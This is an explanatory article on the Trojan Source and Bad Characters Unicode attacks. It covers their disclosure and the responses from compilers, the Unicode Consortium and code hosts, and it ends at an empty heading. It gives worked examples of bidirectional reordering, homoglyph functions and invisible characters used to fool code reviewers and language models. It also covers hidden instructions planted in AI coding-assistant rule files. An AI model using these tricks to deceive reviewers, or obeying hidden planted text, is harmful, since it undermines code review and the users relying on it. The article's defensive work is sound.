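# How industry and standards bodies responded to Nicholas Boucher's Trojan Source and Bad Characters findings

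## The two attacks and how they were disclosed

Trojan Source and Bad Characters are two closely related attacks that researchers at the University of Cambridge published in 2021. Both exploit differences between the text a computer stores and the text it displays, which is normally all that a person checks. Trojan Source targets program code, so that the machine runs a different program from the one a reviewer approved. Bad Characters targets software that processes human language, such as translation systems and filters for abusive posts. Nicholas Boucher, then a doctoral student, did most of the work on both attacks, and Boucher's supervisor, Ross Anderson, co-wrote both papers.

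Both attacks work on software that correctly follows Unicode, the standard for digital text, so neither depends on a bug. It was therefore debatable who should fix the problem, and the compiler teams, code hosts, editor makers and standards bodies that received the findings reached very different conclusions.

### Stored text and displayed text

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. The Latin letter a, for example, is U+0061. To display text, a program looks up each number and draws the corresponding shape from the font. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, processes the numbers rather than the shapes, as does a language model.

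The difference is usually harmless, except when two different numbers produce the same shape or a number produces no shape. The order of the characters on screen can also differ from their order in the file. English runs from left to right, Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and a single line may mix them. The file stores characters in the order in which someone would read or type them, and a set of rules called the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm determines where each one appears on the screen.

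Those rules do not always produce the order a writer wants, so Unicode also includes bidirectional control characters, which are invisible and change the direction in which nearby text is displayed. One of them, U+202E, makes the text after it run from right to left. If a file contains U+202E followed by 4321, the screen shows 1234. Each such control should have a matching closing character. Without one, the control is unterminated and stays in effect until the end of the line.

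### Four tricks against language systems

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four ways to change a stored text while keeping the displayed text the same or nearly so. The examples below come from Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), which reworks the paper.

| Trick | What the file holds | What the reader sees |
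|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, which display as nothing | 123, then 97 copies of U+200C | 123 |
| Homoglyphs, which look like another character but have a different code point | paypal, with the Cyrillic а (U+0430) for the Latin a | paypal |
| Reordering, with bidirectional control characters | Send money to account, then U+202E, then 4321 | Send money to account 1234 |
| Deletion characters, which erase or overwrite their neighbors | Hello, a carriage return, then Goodbye World | Goodbye World |

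Google Translate translated the altered "paypal" as the Russian word for "father". A system translating the bank instruction into French kept the stored digits, so the French reader would have sent the money to account 4321. Deletion characters are the least practical of the four kinds of injection because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to submit the raw text directly. Still, Boucher and colleagues found that one well-placed injection of any kind could significantly degrade a vulnerable model's performance.

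Spammers already knew some of these techniques. Boucher cites a 2018 discussion among the developers of SpamAssassin, a spam filter, about zero-width characters in extortion emails. By 2021, more language systems were in use, so more people had a reason to fool them.

### A Python function that returns early

The Bad Characters paper appeared online on 18 June 2021, and eight days later its authors had turned to compilers. Boucher and Anderson's central idea in *Trojan Source* is to reorder the displayed characters in source code so that they form a different but still valid program. A random reordering would achieve little, because it would look like garbage and a reviewer would notice.

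Their Python example concerns a bank in which Alice has 100. A function subtracts money from an account, and the program calls it to take 50 from Alice. A reviewer who opens the file sees these two lines in the function:

```
''' Subtract funds from bank account then return; '''
bank[account] -= amount
```

The first line is a docstring, a note between triple quotation marks that describes the function and does nothing when the program runs. The second line subtracts the money. Alice should end up with 50.

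The file actually holds something else. Here `[RLI]` stands for the right-to-left isolate, U+2067, a bidirectional control character that sets off the text after it and lays it out from right to left:

```
''' Subtract funds from bank account then [RLI]''' ;return
bank[account] -= amount
```

The Python interpreter reads the characters in stored order, so it ends the docstring at the second set of quotation marks, straight after the control character. The semicolon lets another statement follow on the same line. That statement is `return`, which ends the function before the subtraction runs, so Alice keeps her 100.

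The display software follows the control. It puts the closing quotation marks at the far right, the semicolon to their left, and the word "return" to the left of that. The letters inside "return" stay in order because Latin letters have their own direction. The reader sees an English sentence inside a properly closed docstring. The control has no closing character, but the end of the line cancels it, so the next line looks normal.

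Python reports no error because the isolate comes before the docstring's closing quotation marks, so the interpreter treats it as part of the string. Most languages reject a stray control character among their instructions but are far more permissive inside comments, which the compiler ignores, and strings, which may hold almost any character. The Bidirectional Algorithm, however, gives quotation marks no special meaning, so the isolate also changes the order in which the real code after them is displayed. That code consists entirely of ordinary characters that Python accepts.

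The same method can put a security check inside a comment while the screen shows it as live code, or lengthen a string so that a comparison fails. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve languages, including C, Java, JavaScript, Rust and Go. They also note that the control characters survive copying and pasting, so a developer who pastes a snippet from a web forum can unknowingly add the attack to a program.

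Their paper also describes a variant that doesn't reorder any characters. An attacker defines a second function whose name contains a homoglyph, such as `sayHello` with a Cyrillic Н, and calls it where a reader expects the original. A counterfeit `hashPassword` could leak each password over the network and then return the same value as the real function.

Boucher (2021) announced the findings on a public security mailing list in *Trojan Source Attacks* and described the attack as novel. Within hours, Engelhardt (2021) replied in *Re: Trojan Source Attacks*, "Not so novel," adding that anyone who knew Unicode had zero-width characters had already made the connection. This criticism is fair about the characters but less fair about the anagram, which takes more than knowing that invisible characters exist.

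### Ninety-nine days under embargo

Boucher and Anderson sent their first reports on 25 July 2021 and set an embargo of 99 days, a period in which recipients could prepare repairs before the attack became public on 1 November. By 4 August they had written to thirteen companies and open-source projects. The list grew to nineteen suppliers as they found more affected products. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. (The two accounts differ slightly on the total. The paper has three further vendors joining through an intermediary, while Boucher's thesis counts the intermediary's additions among the nineteen.)

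Boucher and Anderson (2022) later described the disclosure process in *Talking Trojan*. They treated it as a natural experiment because many organizations had learned of nearly the same flaw at nearly the same time, which made it possible to compare how firms and nonprofits behaved.

Many of the nineteen recipients handled the report badly at first. Seven used an outsourced platform, such as HackerOne, whose staff sort incoming reports before the client sees them. These staff follow a scope set by the client and look for familiar, easily demonstrated flaws, which Trojan Source did not resemble. Boucher recalls that replies often came within hours and that many simply closed the case as no threat. The researchers could usually get a case reopened by asking for a full-time employee of the client company to look at the report. Some companies that ran their own reporting systems also stalled,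 and the researchers got past this by writing to someone they already knew.

Other recipients understood the report and still declined to act. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed it as "Not a Bug", replying that the problem lay in code built to confuse reviewers and that the Java team does not provide review tools. Yarbrough (2021), in *Compilers permit Unicode control and homoglyph characters*, reproduces two arguments from the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The first is that the JavaScript standard requires them to accept these characters. The second is that a JavaScript program may load a file while it is running, when blocking the file could break a live service and a warning might go unread. The second argument is a good reason to scan code earlier. But because either the language or the editor can stop the attack, the developers of each can leave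 the work to the other, as Boucher notes.

Eleven recipients of the disclosures ran bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and five of them paid. The payments ranged from $525 to $5,000 and totaled $11,232. Two of the five had initially refused. Commercial firms were more likely to pay than nonprofit projects, but a correlation of 0.46 across nineteen recipients is weak evidence for a general rule.

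On 9 September the researchers turned to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate disclosures with the backing of the US government's cybersecurity agency. CERT/CC took the case the same day and opened a private message board where the vendors could talk to each other, which spared the researchers a growing number of separate email threads. It also brought in more vendors, some of them late. Yarbrough, writing for CERT/CC, says it notified Microsoft and the GNU project's compiler team through its channel on 19 October, thirteen days before publication.

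Companies typically pay no bounty for a flaw reported through CERT/CC, so a researcher who wants to be paid does better to approach the paying companies one at a time and tell everyone else later, or never. In *Talking Trojan* (2022), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about their study, Boucher and Anderson call this misalignment of incentives potentially dangerous, and Boucher recommends that bounty programs also reward reports that come through shared channels.

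The flaws still had no CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records, which are public, numbered entries that let everyone refer to the same flaw. The affected supplier usually issues the record, and Boucher had hoped that one of the recipients would do so, but none did. On 18 October the researchers applied to MITRE, the organization that sponsors the CVE program, and MITRE issued two records the same day: CVE-2021-42574 for the reordering attack and CVE-2021-42694 for the homoglyph attack.

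Both CVE records attribute the flaws to the Unicode specification rather than to any particular compiler or editor. NVD's *CVE-2021-42574* places the reordering flaw in the Bidirectional Algorithm, and NVD's *CVE-2021-42694* places the homoglyph flaw in the standard's character definitions. Both records are now labelled "disputed" and include alternative wording from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard. In the copy of the reordering record in GCVE's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021), the Consortium attributes the issue to the nature of international text. Even so, recipients gave the reports visibly more attention once they had the CVE numbers, which surprised Boucher, since MITRE appeared to take no view on whether a reported flaw was real.

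Also on 18 October, the researchers wrote to a closed mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list limits embargoes to 14 days, a period that ended on the release date. Writing to it mattered because some open-source projects, including the GNU compiler, advertised no confidential way to report a flaw, but companies such as Red Hat employ contributors to those projects who could prepare patches in private.

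Bad Characters drew a much weaker response. Boucher assumed that bounty programs would consider flaws in language models out of scope, so he notified contacts at the affected companies instead. More than two years later, almost nothing had changed except for a partial fix to Google Translate. The thesis offers several reasons: retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than operating system developers, and the press paid less attention. Security teams and machine-learning teams could also each expect the other to act. These reasons are plausible, but part of the difference may come from how hard the researchers pushed. Trojan Source was disclosed to its recipients with a publication date, and it later had CVE numbers and a CERT/CC case.

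### The search of GitHub

Before publication, Boucher and Anderson also looked for earlier uses of the reordering attack. They wrote a search pattern for unterminated controls inside comments and strings. GitHub, which hosts program code, ran it on the public commits (saved sets of changes) it had received from January to mid-October 2021, excluding those that contained only markup languages. The search covered more than a billion commits and returned 7,444, which led to 2,096 distinct files that were still public.

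False positives made up 98.8% of the results. Some files had a left-to-right control at the start of a file path. Others contained templates for translated messages or malformed strings in right-to-left languages. Boucher and Anderson suspect that most of the false positives came from developer tools that insert the controls incorrectly.

The remaining 1.2% used techniques similar to Trojan Source. Slither, a tool that checks smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), already scanned for right-to-left overrides and included a sample that swapped two variables on the screen. Several JavaScript files used text-direction controls to make their code harder to read, which is not necessarily malicious. Some programs disguised file name extensions, an old trick for spreading malware by email. Two recipients of the confidential reports had tried out the attack in public before the embargo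 ended.

None of the cases the paper describes is a backdoor that got past a reviewer. Rust contributors searched every package ever submitted to the language's public registry and found no sign of the attack either. This is decent evidence that reordering attacks were rare in public code in 2021. It doesn't cover private code, or homoglyphs and invisible characters, since the GitHub pattern matched only unterminated controls.

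Boucher and Anderson argue that a false-positive share of 98.8% does not rule out using the same test as an automatic check in a compiler. Their figures support them, because the pattern matched fewer than one commit in 130,000, so most projects would never see a false alarm. False alarms would mainly affect people who write software in Hebrew or Arabic, or who translate it into those languages.

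## Compiler checks and the Unicode Consortium's guidance

Boucher and Anderson wanted the main defense to be in compilers and interpreters, because every program passes through one before it runs. Their simplest proposal is that languages and their compilers reject bidirectional control characters in source code. A programmer who needs one in the program's output can still write an escape sequence, a run of visible characters such as `\u202E` that the compiler converts to the control character. A full ban would create problems for people who comment their code in Hebrew or Arabic and use the controls to keep the comments readable, so Boucher and Anderson prefer a narrower rule that forbids only unterminated controls in comments and strings. They want the check on by default, with a dedicated option to turn it off.

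The narrower rule relies on the closing character, which ends a control's effect at a known place. If a closing character had come before the docstring's final quotation marks, the isolate in the Python example could have moved only the words inside the docstring. Boucher and Anderson conclude that controls closed this way cannot distort the code outside comments and strings.

Closing a bidirectional control keeps an isolate from reordering neighboring text, but it does not always do so for the older controls, embeddings and overrides. The Bidirectional Algorithm still treats a closed right-to-left embedding as right-to-left text when positioning adjacent punctuation. For example, a file might contain the call `copy("live", "backup")`, with a closed right-to-left embedding around the text of each string. The comma and quotation marks in the middle sit between two right-to-left stretches,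 so they run right to left too, and the screen shows the arguments swapped, as `copy("backup", "live")`.

### Rust's ban and GCC's warning

Rust's developers chose the stricter rule in version 1.56.1, released on the day of the disclosure. They added two lints, one for strings and one for comments, that detect the nine embedding, override, isolate and closing characters (U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069). A match stops compilation even if the control is terminated, and the error message includes a suggested escape sequence to use instead.

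The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) calls the ban a proactive measure, since the flaw is not in the compiler. The team had scanned crates.io, Rust's public registry, and found only five packages with any of the nine code points, none used maliciously. The ban therefore affected almost no existing public Rust code, though the scarcity of these characters may also mean that few of the registry's authors write comments in Hebrew or Arabic.

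GCC, the GNU project's compiler collection, got the narrower rule, and as a warning rather than an error. Marek Polacek, a GCC developer at Red Hat, posted the patch on the day of the disclosure and merged it on 17 November 2021 for GCC 12. In the bug report, *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters*, Polacek (2021) wrote, "This is not a compiler bug," and presented the new option, `-Wbidi-chars`, as a mitigation. It has three levels:

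- `none` turns the warning off.
- `unpaired`, the default, warns about unterminated controls in comments, strings, character constants and identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on).
- `any` warns about every bidirectional control character, terminated or not, and about directional marks.

The tests in Polacek's *libcpp* patch (2021) require GCC to warn by default if a comment opens a bidirectional control on one line and closes it on the next. The warning is correct because the end of the first line has already cancelled the control. The tests also require GCC not to warn about directional marks at the default level. The option applies to C, C++ and Objective-C. Polacek had not tested it with Fortran, and another developer, Jakub Jelinek, pointed out that GCC's Go and D compilers had the same problem.

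A warning about a deceptive line is of little use if it prints the line in its deceptive form. David Malcolm, Polacek's colleague, tried the first version on the researchers' own examples and had trouble understanding the results for exactly that reason, as corbet (2022) reports in *Malcolm*, an item on the Linux news site LWN. Malcolm changed GCC to print the code points of non-ASCII characters in these warnings. A line that looks like a live check for administrator rights now appears like this:

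```
/*<U+202E> } <U+2066>if (isAdmin)<U+2069> <U+2066> begin admins only */
```

The reader can see that the whole line is a comment and that the check never runs. GCC also underlines and names each unterminated control and marks where the comment ends.

Within two weeks of the merge, Stephan Bergmann reported a problem on GCC's mailing list. The source code of LibreOffice, an office suite, contains the line `aText = u"\u202D" + aText;`, which puts a left-to-right override in front of text. GCC warned about the line because the string has no closing character, although the programmer had written the control as an escape sequence visible to reviewers. Polacek (2021, *libcpp*) replied that ignoring escapes might still be dangerous, because the control becomes invisible once the program prints the string.

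By January the warning was breaking LibreOffice's build, and GCC's developers classed the problem as a regression, a change that makes working code fail. *-Wbidi-chars should not warn about UCNs* (Polacek, 2022) describes the fix, which stops the default check from looking at escapes, known in C as universal character names (UCNs). Programmers can turn that part of the check back on by adding `ucn` to the option. The change removed little protection, since Trojan Source depends on the reviewer not seeing the control character, and an escape is visible in the source.

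### Whether this is a compiler's job

Other projects did less. LLVM added checks to clang-tidy, its lint tool, but kept them out of the Clang compiler for performance reasons. The Java team considered the problem one for code editors to solve. A contributor to Go had described a trick similar to the lengthened string in a public issue years earlier, but no patch followed. Python's developers published PEP 672, an informational document that explains how Unicode can make Python code misleading but does not change the language. When Boucher and Anderson's paper appeared at a conference in 2023, none of the affected languages had changed its specification, so all still formally permitted the attack.

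Solidity, a language for smart contracts, was the only one of the twelve tested languages whose compiler had a partial defense before the disclosure. The compiler rejected embeddings and overrides but not isolates, which let Boucher and Anderson get their attack past it.

Opponents of compiler checks argue that a compiler's job is to compile code, not to protect developers from every possible vulnerability. They say that lint tools exist to flag suspicious code, and that leaving the work to them keeps compilers fast. The Unicode Consortium's guidance, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), adds that the danger arises only when a person looks at the code, so a compiler that processes machine-generated code should not need complicated rules about how that code would look on a screen. Leroy and Davis also note that language specifications usually change more slowly than Unicode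 does. They object to building such rules into the language, but not to compiler warnings.

On the other side, Boucher and Anderson point out that most C compilers already warn about `gets`, an unsafe function for reading input. The comparison is imperfect, because `gets` is unsafe wherever it appears, while a bidirectional control character in a Hebrew comment is usually legitimate. Their better argument is that a compiler check protects everyone who upgrades, while clang-tidy protects only the projects that run it. In Red Hat's *Prevent Trojan Source attacks GCC 12* (2022), Malcolm gives "defense in depth" as the reason for working on GCC. The company had also scanned its repositories and added detection elsewhere in its workflow. Both GCC and Rust check comments by default, so some compiler teams evidently accept the slowdown.

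### The Unicode Consortium's different answer

The Consortium began its own work in January 2022, when Davis, Leroy and colleagues (2022) used *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* to propose a working group on misleading source code. They planned to seek more accurate wording in the CVE records and to write guidance for developers, but not to change the Bidirectional Algorithm. They noted that the controls had been in Unicode since its first version in 1991 and that several existing documents already described the risks, but conceded that few compiler developers had found and applied that material.

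Davis and colleagues also pointed out that misleading reordering can occur without any control characters, because Hebrew and Arabic letters cause it by themselves. Many reports of Trojan Source had missed this. At that stage they still favored something close to a ban on the control characters. Lint tools could require programmers to write them as escapes, which would handle many of the cases. They also considered an exception for comments that run to the end of a line, since no code follows on that line for a control character to reorder.

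The first results came in September 2022, according to *Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023). Annex 9, which defines the Bidirectional Algorithm, gained a longer example of how to display program code. Annex 31, which covers identifiers and syntax, was revised to make clear that its rules on spaces and punctuation apply to programming languages. The following month, *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2022) put forward further amendments and a full draft of a new standard. The Consortium announced the result, Technical Standard 55, in September 2023 and retired the working group.

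Version 2 followed in January 2024 and was still current in August 2026. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling* lists one correction in that version, to the advice on comparing names in languages that ignore capitalization.

Technical Standard 55 omits the earlier preference for escapes and advises that tools "should not prohibit" the controls, because people need them to write readable right-to-left text. For example, a Hebrew comment that cites an English document title and a section number can appear in the wrong order without a control. Leroy and Davis accept a warning where a control's effect spreads from one part of the code to another, which is close to GCC's default. But their main remedy is to change how software displays code.

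An editor should divide each line into atoms, the standard's term for pieces whose order matters in the programming language, such as a name, an operator, a quotation mark, or the text between two quotation marks. It should then display the atoms in one fixed direction and apply the Bidirectional Algorithm only inside each atom. In the Python example, the docstring's text, its closing quotation marks, the semicolon and `return` would all be separate atoms. The isolate could rearrange the words of the docstring, but `return` would stay outside the quotation marks, where a reviewer could see it.

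People also read code in emails, terminals and error messages, where the software does not recognize atoms. Leroy and Davis therefore specify a conversion that makes a file read correctly as plain text. It removes directional marks from the spaces between atoms and inserts a left-to-right mark wherever right-to-left text might otherwise affect what follows. If it cannot make a line safe, it reports an error. To guard against attacks, a project can require every file to go through the conversion. The programming language must accept these marks between its tokens (the names, symbols and other units that a compiler reads), as Ada 2012 and Rust do.

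The conversion conflicts with the compiler checks. If a comment begins with Hebrew or Arabic text, the conversion puts U+2068, an isolate, in front of it. Rust's comment lint rejects U+2068 by default, so a Rust programmer who follows the Consortium's advice can end up with a file that won't compile. If the comment runs to the end of the line, the conversion leaves the isolate unterminated because the line break cancels it, but GCC flags unterminated isolates by default. The Consortium's advice is better for people who write in right-to-left scripts, but it requires support from editors and language-aware tools, while a ban requires only a list of characters.

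### Misleading code without the banned characters

The standard's own examples show how much a ban leaves open. One is a line of Rust, in which `[RLM]` stands for the right-to-left mark, U+200F:

```
return x [RLM]<<[RLM] 8;
```

The operator `<<` shifts the bits of a number to the left. Between two right-to-left marks (U+200F), it counts as right-to-left text, so the Bidirectional Algorithm mirrors it and the reviewer sees `>>`, a right shift. Rust accepts the line because it treats directional marks as spaces. The lints miss it because U+200F is not one of their nine code points, and because they check only strings and comments, while these marks are outside both. Allowing directional marks in code makes the Consortium's conversion possible, but it also makes this attack possible, although running the conversion would remove the two marks.

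A C++ example puts the marks inside strings. The program should print "encountered 0 errors" when there are none, and the file holds this choice:

```
(errors == 0 ? "[RLM]" : " 0 [RLM]")
```

Everything between the two marks runs right to left, so the screen shows `(errors == 0 ? " 0 " : "")`. The reader thinks the program prints the zero when there are no errors, but it does the reverse. GCC's default level allows this, but the `any` level catches it.

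The Ada example needs no invisible characters. A loop appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from alef, the first letter, to tav, the last. In the file, the range runs from tav to alef, but the two letters and the punctuation between them display right to left, so alef appears first. Since tav comes after alef in Unicode, the range is empty and the loop never runs. No list of forbidden control characters could catch this, and adding Hebrew letters to the list would stop programmers from using Hebrew. Displaying the line atom by atom solves the problem.

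After the disclosure, open-source contributors suggested another trick to Boucher and Anderson. In many languages, `*/` ends a comment. If an attacker puts a zero-width space between the asterisk and the slash, the comment looks finished to a reviewer, but the compiler still treats the following lines as part of it and leaves out any security check they contain. The line separator, U+2028, can have a similar effect at the end of a one-line comment in C. Many editors start a new line there but the compiler does not, so code that appears below the comment is inside it.

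Going by the characters that each check covers, the results are as follows:

| Deception | Rust's lints | GCC, default | GCC, `any` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unterminated control in a comment | Stop compilation | Warns | Warns |
| Closed embeddings in two neighboring strings | Stop compilation | Silent | Warns |
| Right-to-left marks inside strings | Silent | Silent | Warns |
| Hebrew letters with no controls | Silent | Silent | Silent |
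| Zero-width space inside `*/` | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Line separator at the end of a comment | Silent | Silent | Silent |

To catch false comment endings, Leroy and Davis recommend a warning whenever a comment contains a lookalike of its own closing symbol, such as a mathematical asterisk followed by a slash, since legitimate comments rarely contain one. They advise against the same test for strings, where curly quotation marks are common and would cause constant false alarms.

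### Names that look alike

Homoglyphs need a different check, because a name is a problem only when another name looks like it. Leroy and Davis give a C program that appears to fill a whole grid of numbers with zeros. The inner loop's variable is a Cyrillic і, but the line that writes the zeros uses the outer loop's Latin i, so the program changes only the grid's diagonal.

Boucher and Anderson got their two `sayHello` functions to work in ten of the twelve languages they tested, all but Assembly and Solidity. GCC 7.6, an old version, was an exception among the C compilers and rejected the Cyrillic letter with an error. GCC has since begun to accept such letters in names, according to Polacek's notes on the new `-Wbidi-chars` option, which does not check for homoglyphs.

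Rust had the best defense, which predates Trojan Source. Its developers added three warnings when Rust 1.53 first allowed non-ASCII names. The compiler warns when two names in the same package look alike, when a script appears in a package only through letters that resemble those of another script, and when a name contains characters that Unicode advises against in identifiers. Boucher and Anderson's test set off the second warning, and they praised its design. But the compiler still produced the deceptive program, because a warning doesn't stop compilation.

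Rust compares names without accounting for how right-to-left text is reordered on screen, so it misses some pairs that look identical. For example, a name made of a, the Hebrew letter alef and 1, in that order, looks the same as one made of a, 1 and alef, because a digit after a Hebrew letter appears to its left. The Consortium wrote a function for this case, bidiSkeleton, and scheduled it for the October 2023 release of ICU, its widely used software library, but Version 2 of the standard still listed Rust's gap in January 2024. Rust also exempts lookalikes within the basic Latin set, such as the letter O and the digit 0, which programming fonts usually distinguish.

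## Warnings in code hosts and editors

Reviewers usually read code in an editor or on a code host such as GitHub, so a Trojan Source attack has to fool them there. Editors and code hosts can protect them by putting a banner above the file, drawing each hidden character as a visible symbol or code point, or laying out the line in the correct order, as Technical Standard 55 recommends. A banner is easy to add but leaves the reader to find the problem. A visible symbol marks the exact place, though the text around it may still appear in the wrong order.

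### What the tools displayed in 2021

In October 2021 Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in ten editors and on the websites of GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, using Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. All three websites showed the deceptive version of the reordering attack in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also showed it on every system, as did Apple's Xcode.

A few editors already revealed the attack. Vim printed the code points of the control characters on macOS and Ubuntu, though it garbled the line on Windows. IntelliJ and Notepad++ also made the control characters visible, while Sublime Text ignored them and displayed the text in its stored order. Emacs printed underscores on macOS but showed the deceptive line on Windows and Ubuntu. An attacker who knew which editor a project's reviewers used could therefore test attacks beforehand and choose one that the editor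 would not reveal.

Homoglyphs fooled almost everything. The only exceptions were Eclipse and Vim on Windows, and both merely failed to draw the Cyrillic letter properly.

Syntax highlighting, which Boucher and Anderson had hoped would help, did not reliably expose the attacks. Many editors color comments differently from live code, so a security check hidden inside a comment might appear in the wrong color. But the coloring depended on both the editor and the attack, and some attacks looked normal. The cursor also tends to jump around when someone moves through a reordered line with the arrow keys. A reviewer skimming a long change has little reason to do that, though, and Boucher and Anderson doubted that most developers would notice either sign.

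### The first round of repairs

GitHub added its banner on 31 October 2021, the day before the public disclosure. In its announcement, *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, GitHub advises readers to open the file in an editor that shows hidden characters and check that each one is necessary. People who put the characters there on purpose can ignore the banner. The table shows the 2021 test results alongside the later changes to five of the tools.

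| Tool | October 2021 test | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Deceptive line | Banner, plus code points for the controls |
| GitLab | Deceptive line | Makes controls and possible homoglyphs visible |
| Bitbucket | Deceptive line | Makes controls visible and highlights them |
| Visual Studio Code | Deceptive line | Makes controls visible, and later highlights homoglyphs and other invisible characters |
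| Emacs | Deceptive line on Windows and Ubuntu | Highlights controls that a heuristic finds suspicious |

These changes only inform the reader, so a developer can still merge, compile and run the code. The three hosts show their warnings automatically, and Visual Studio Code's are on by default.

Atlassian, which owns Bitbucket, applied the same highlighting to its other products, including the issue tracker Jira and the documentation tool Confluence. This is useful because developers copy code from tickets and internal manuals as well as from repositories. Hovering over a highlighted character shows a short explanation, except on mobile devices, where readers see only the highlight.

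Visual Studio Code went further than the others. Its release notes, *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021), cite the CVE record and illustrate the problem with a bank-transfer function call containing two hidden control characters. From that version on, the editor displays such characters by default. The next month's notes, *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021), extend the default to "all uncommon invisible characters in source code" and to characters that resemble ASCII ones.

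Microsoft's developers acknowledged that Visual Studio Code's warnings would not catch everything, because the check for lookalike characters is a heuristic and its results depend on the user's font and language. For unfamiliar code, they recommended Restricted Mode, which highlights every non-ASCII character. The editor uses this mode for folders the user has not marked as trusted.

The new highlighting soon proved too broad because it flagged the many letters in Russian comments that look Latin. Visual Studio Code's *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022) describes a narrower rule for trusted folders, which exempts a non-ASCII word if at least one of its letters does not look like an ASCII character. In the Russian word дом, for example, the middle letter looks like a Latin o, but the editor does not highlight it because д does not look like any ASCII character. The editor still highlights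 a Cyrillic а inside "paypal" because the other letters are Latin.

Mathematical notation remained a problem. In November 2024 a user of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, found that Visual Studio Code drew orange boxes around common mathematical symbols. Halonen (2024), in *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, suggested that other Lean users switch off the highlighting of ambiguous characters, which also removes the editor's protection against homoglyphs. Exempting individual characters would be safer, and Visual Studio Code allows it, but it takes longer than changing one setting.

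### A second banner, for hidden text

GitHub's first banner covered characters that change the order of text, but not invisible text. Invisible text seemed a smaller risk in 2021 because a compiler ignores a hidden sentence in a comment, though a language model may follow it as an instruction.

In May 2025 GitHub began showing a second banner on files that contain hidden Unicode text, and warned that such a file could be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI." The announcement cites *Rules File Backdoor*, a report by the company Pillar Security about hidden instructions in the files that tell AI coding assistants how to write code. It also cites an article about tag characters, which can spell out invisible sentences.

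Like the first banner, the second blocks nothing and directs the reader to Visual Studio Code for a closer look. But according to the editor's November 2021 release notes, Visual Studio Code does not apply its highlighting to Markdown documents by default. Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and lists, is commonly used for instructions to coding assistants. A reader who follows GitHub's advice with those default settings could open a poisoned instruction file and see nothing wrong.

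### The letter that got past curl's reviewers

Neither banner covers homoglyphs, which are visible. James Fuller, a contributor to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, submitted a pull request (a proposed set of changes) that tidied up a group of scripts. Among many genuine edits, it replaced one ASCII letter in a web address with a Unicode lookalike. Neither the reviewers nor the project's automated checks caught the swap. Fuller had made it as a lesson for the developers and later revealed it in a presentation.

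An attacker can replace a letter in a web address with a lookalike from another alphabet, which may cause a script to download a file from a server the attacker owns. GitHub's comparison view marks the line as changed but shows two addresses that look identical, with no indication of what differs. A reconstruction of the trick replaced a Latin g with the Armenian letter ց, and the two were indistinguishable on the screen. Gitea, a rival code host, flagged a similar substitution as unusual.

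When Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, raised the matter with GitHub in May 2025, he got hardly any response at first. The curl project then wrote its own check, which runs automatically on every proposed change. It examines every non-ASCII character in the repository and fails unless a short list allows the character everywhere or allows the file to contain others. The developers also replaced non-ASCII characters in existing test files, some of which were there by mistake, with escape sequences or plain ASCII.

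Within a day of the complaint becoming public, GitHub replied that it had opened an internal security issue and was working on a fix for homoglyphs. The hidden-text banner from earlier in the month does not provide that fix.

Curl's check is stronger than any of the banners because it blocks the change instead of relying on someone to read a warning. It resembles the build-time scan that Boucher and Anderson recommended for projects whose compilers offered no protection, but it also covers homoglyphs and invisible characters. The check is practical for curl because its source is nearly all ASCII. A project with comments in Hebrew or Japanese would have to allow so many characters that the check would offer much less protection.

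### GlassWorm

The first large attack to rely on invisible characters in code came in October 2025, and it used characters that the 2021 research had not featured. On 17 October, attackers compromised seven Visual Studio Code extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace separate from Microsoft's, according to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*. By the next day ten extensions were delivering the malware, and on 19 October another turned up in Microsoft's marketplace. Koi Security, which discovered the campaign and named it GlassWorm, counted about 35,800 installations. The malware stole passwords and access tokens for GitHub and for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and targeted 49 cryptocurrency wallet extensions.

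Koi called GlassWorm self-propagating because it could use stolen credentials to infect more packages, but Open VSX disputed this. Open VSX removed the infected extensions, considered the incident contained by 21 October and announced further security measures. But on 6 November, Koi found three more infected extensions there, with about 10,000 downloads in total. SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Malware Returns to Open VSX, Emerges on GitHub* also reports that another company, Aikido Security, had found similar hidden code in GitHub repositories.

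A larger wave followed in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* reports that Aikido found at least 151 GitHub repositories that the attackers had compromised between 3 and 9 March. The campaign then spread to npm and the extension marketplace. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* combines several companies' findings and gives a total of more than 433 affected repositories, packages and extensions. That total overstates the number of Unicode attacks, because more than 200 of the entries are Python repositories in which the attackers disguised the code with conventional encoding instead of invisible characters.

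GitHub's hidden-text banner was ten months old by then. It could warn someone who opened an infected file on the website, but it could not stop an attacker with a stolen account from uploading one. In the Python repositories, the attackers added their code to the latest genuine commit and overwrote the project's history, keeping the original author and message, so there was no pull request to review. Elsewhere they surrounded the malicious code with plausible improvements, which Aikido suspected they had written with AI's help.

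### A hidden payload needs visible code

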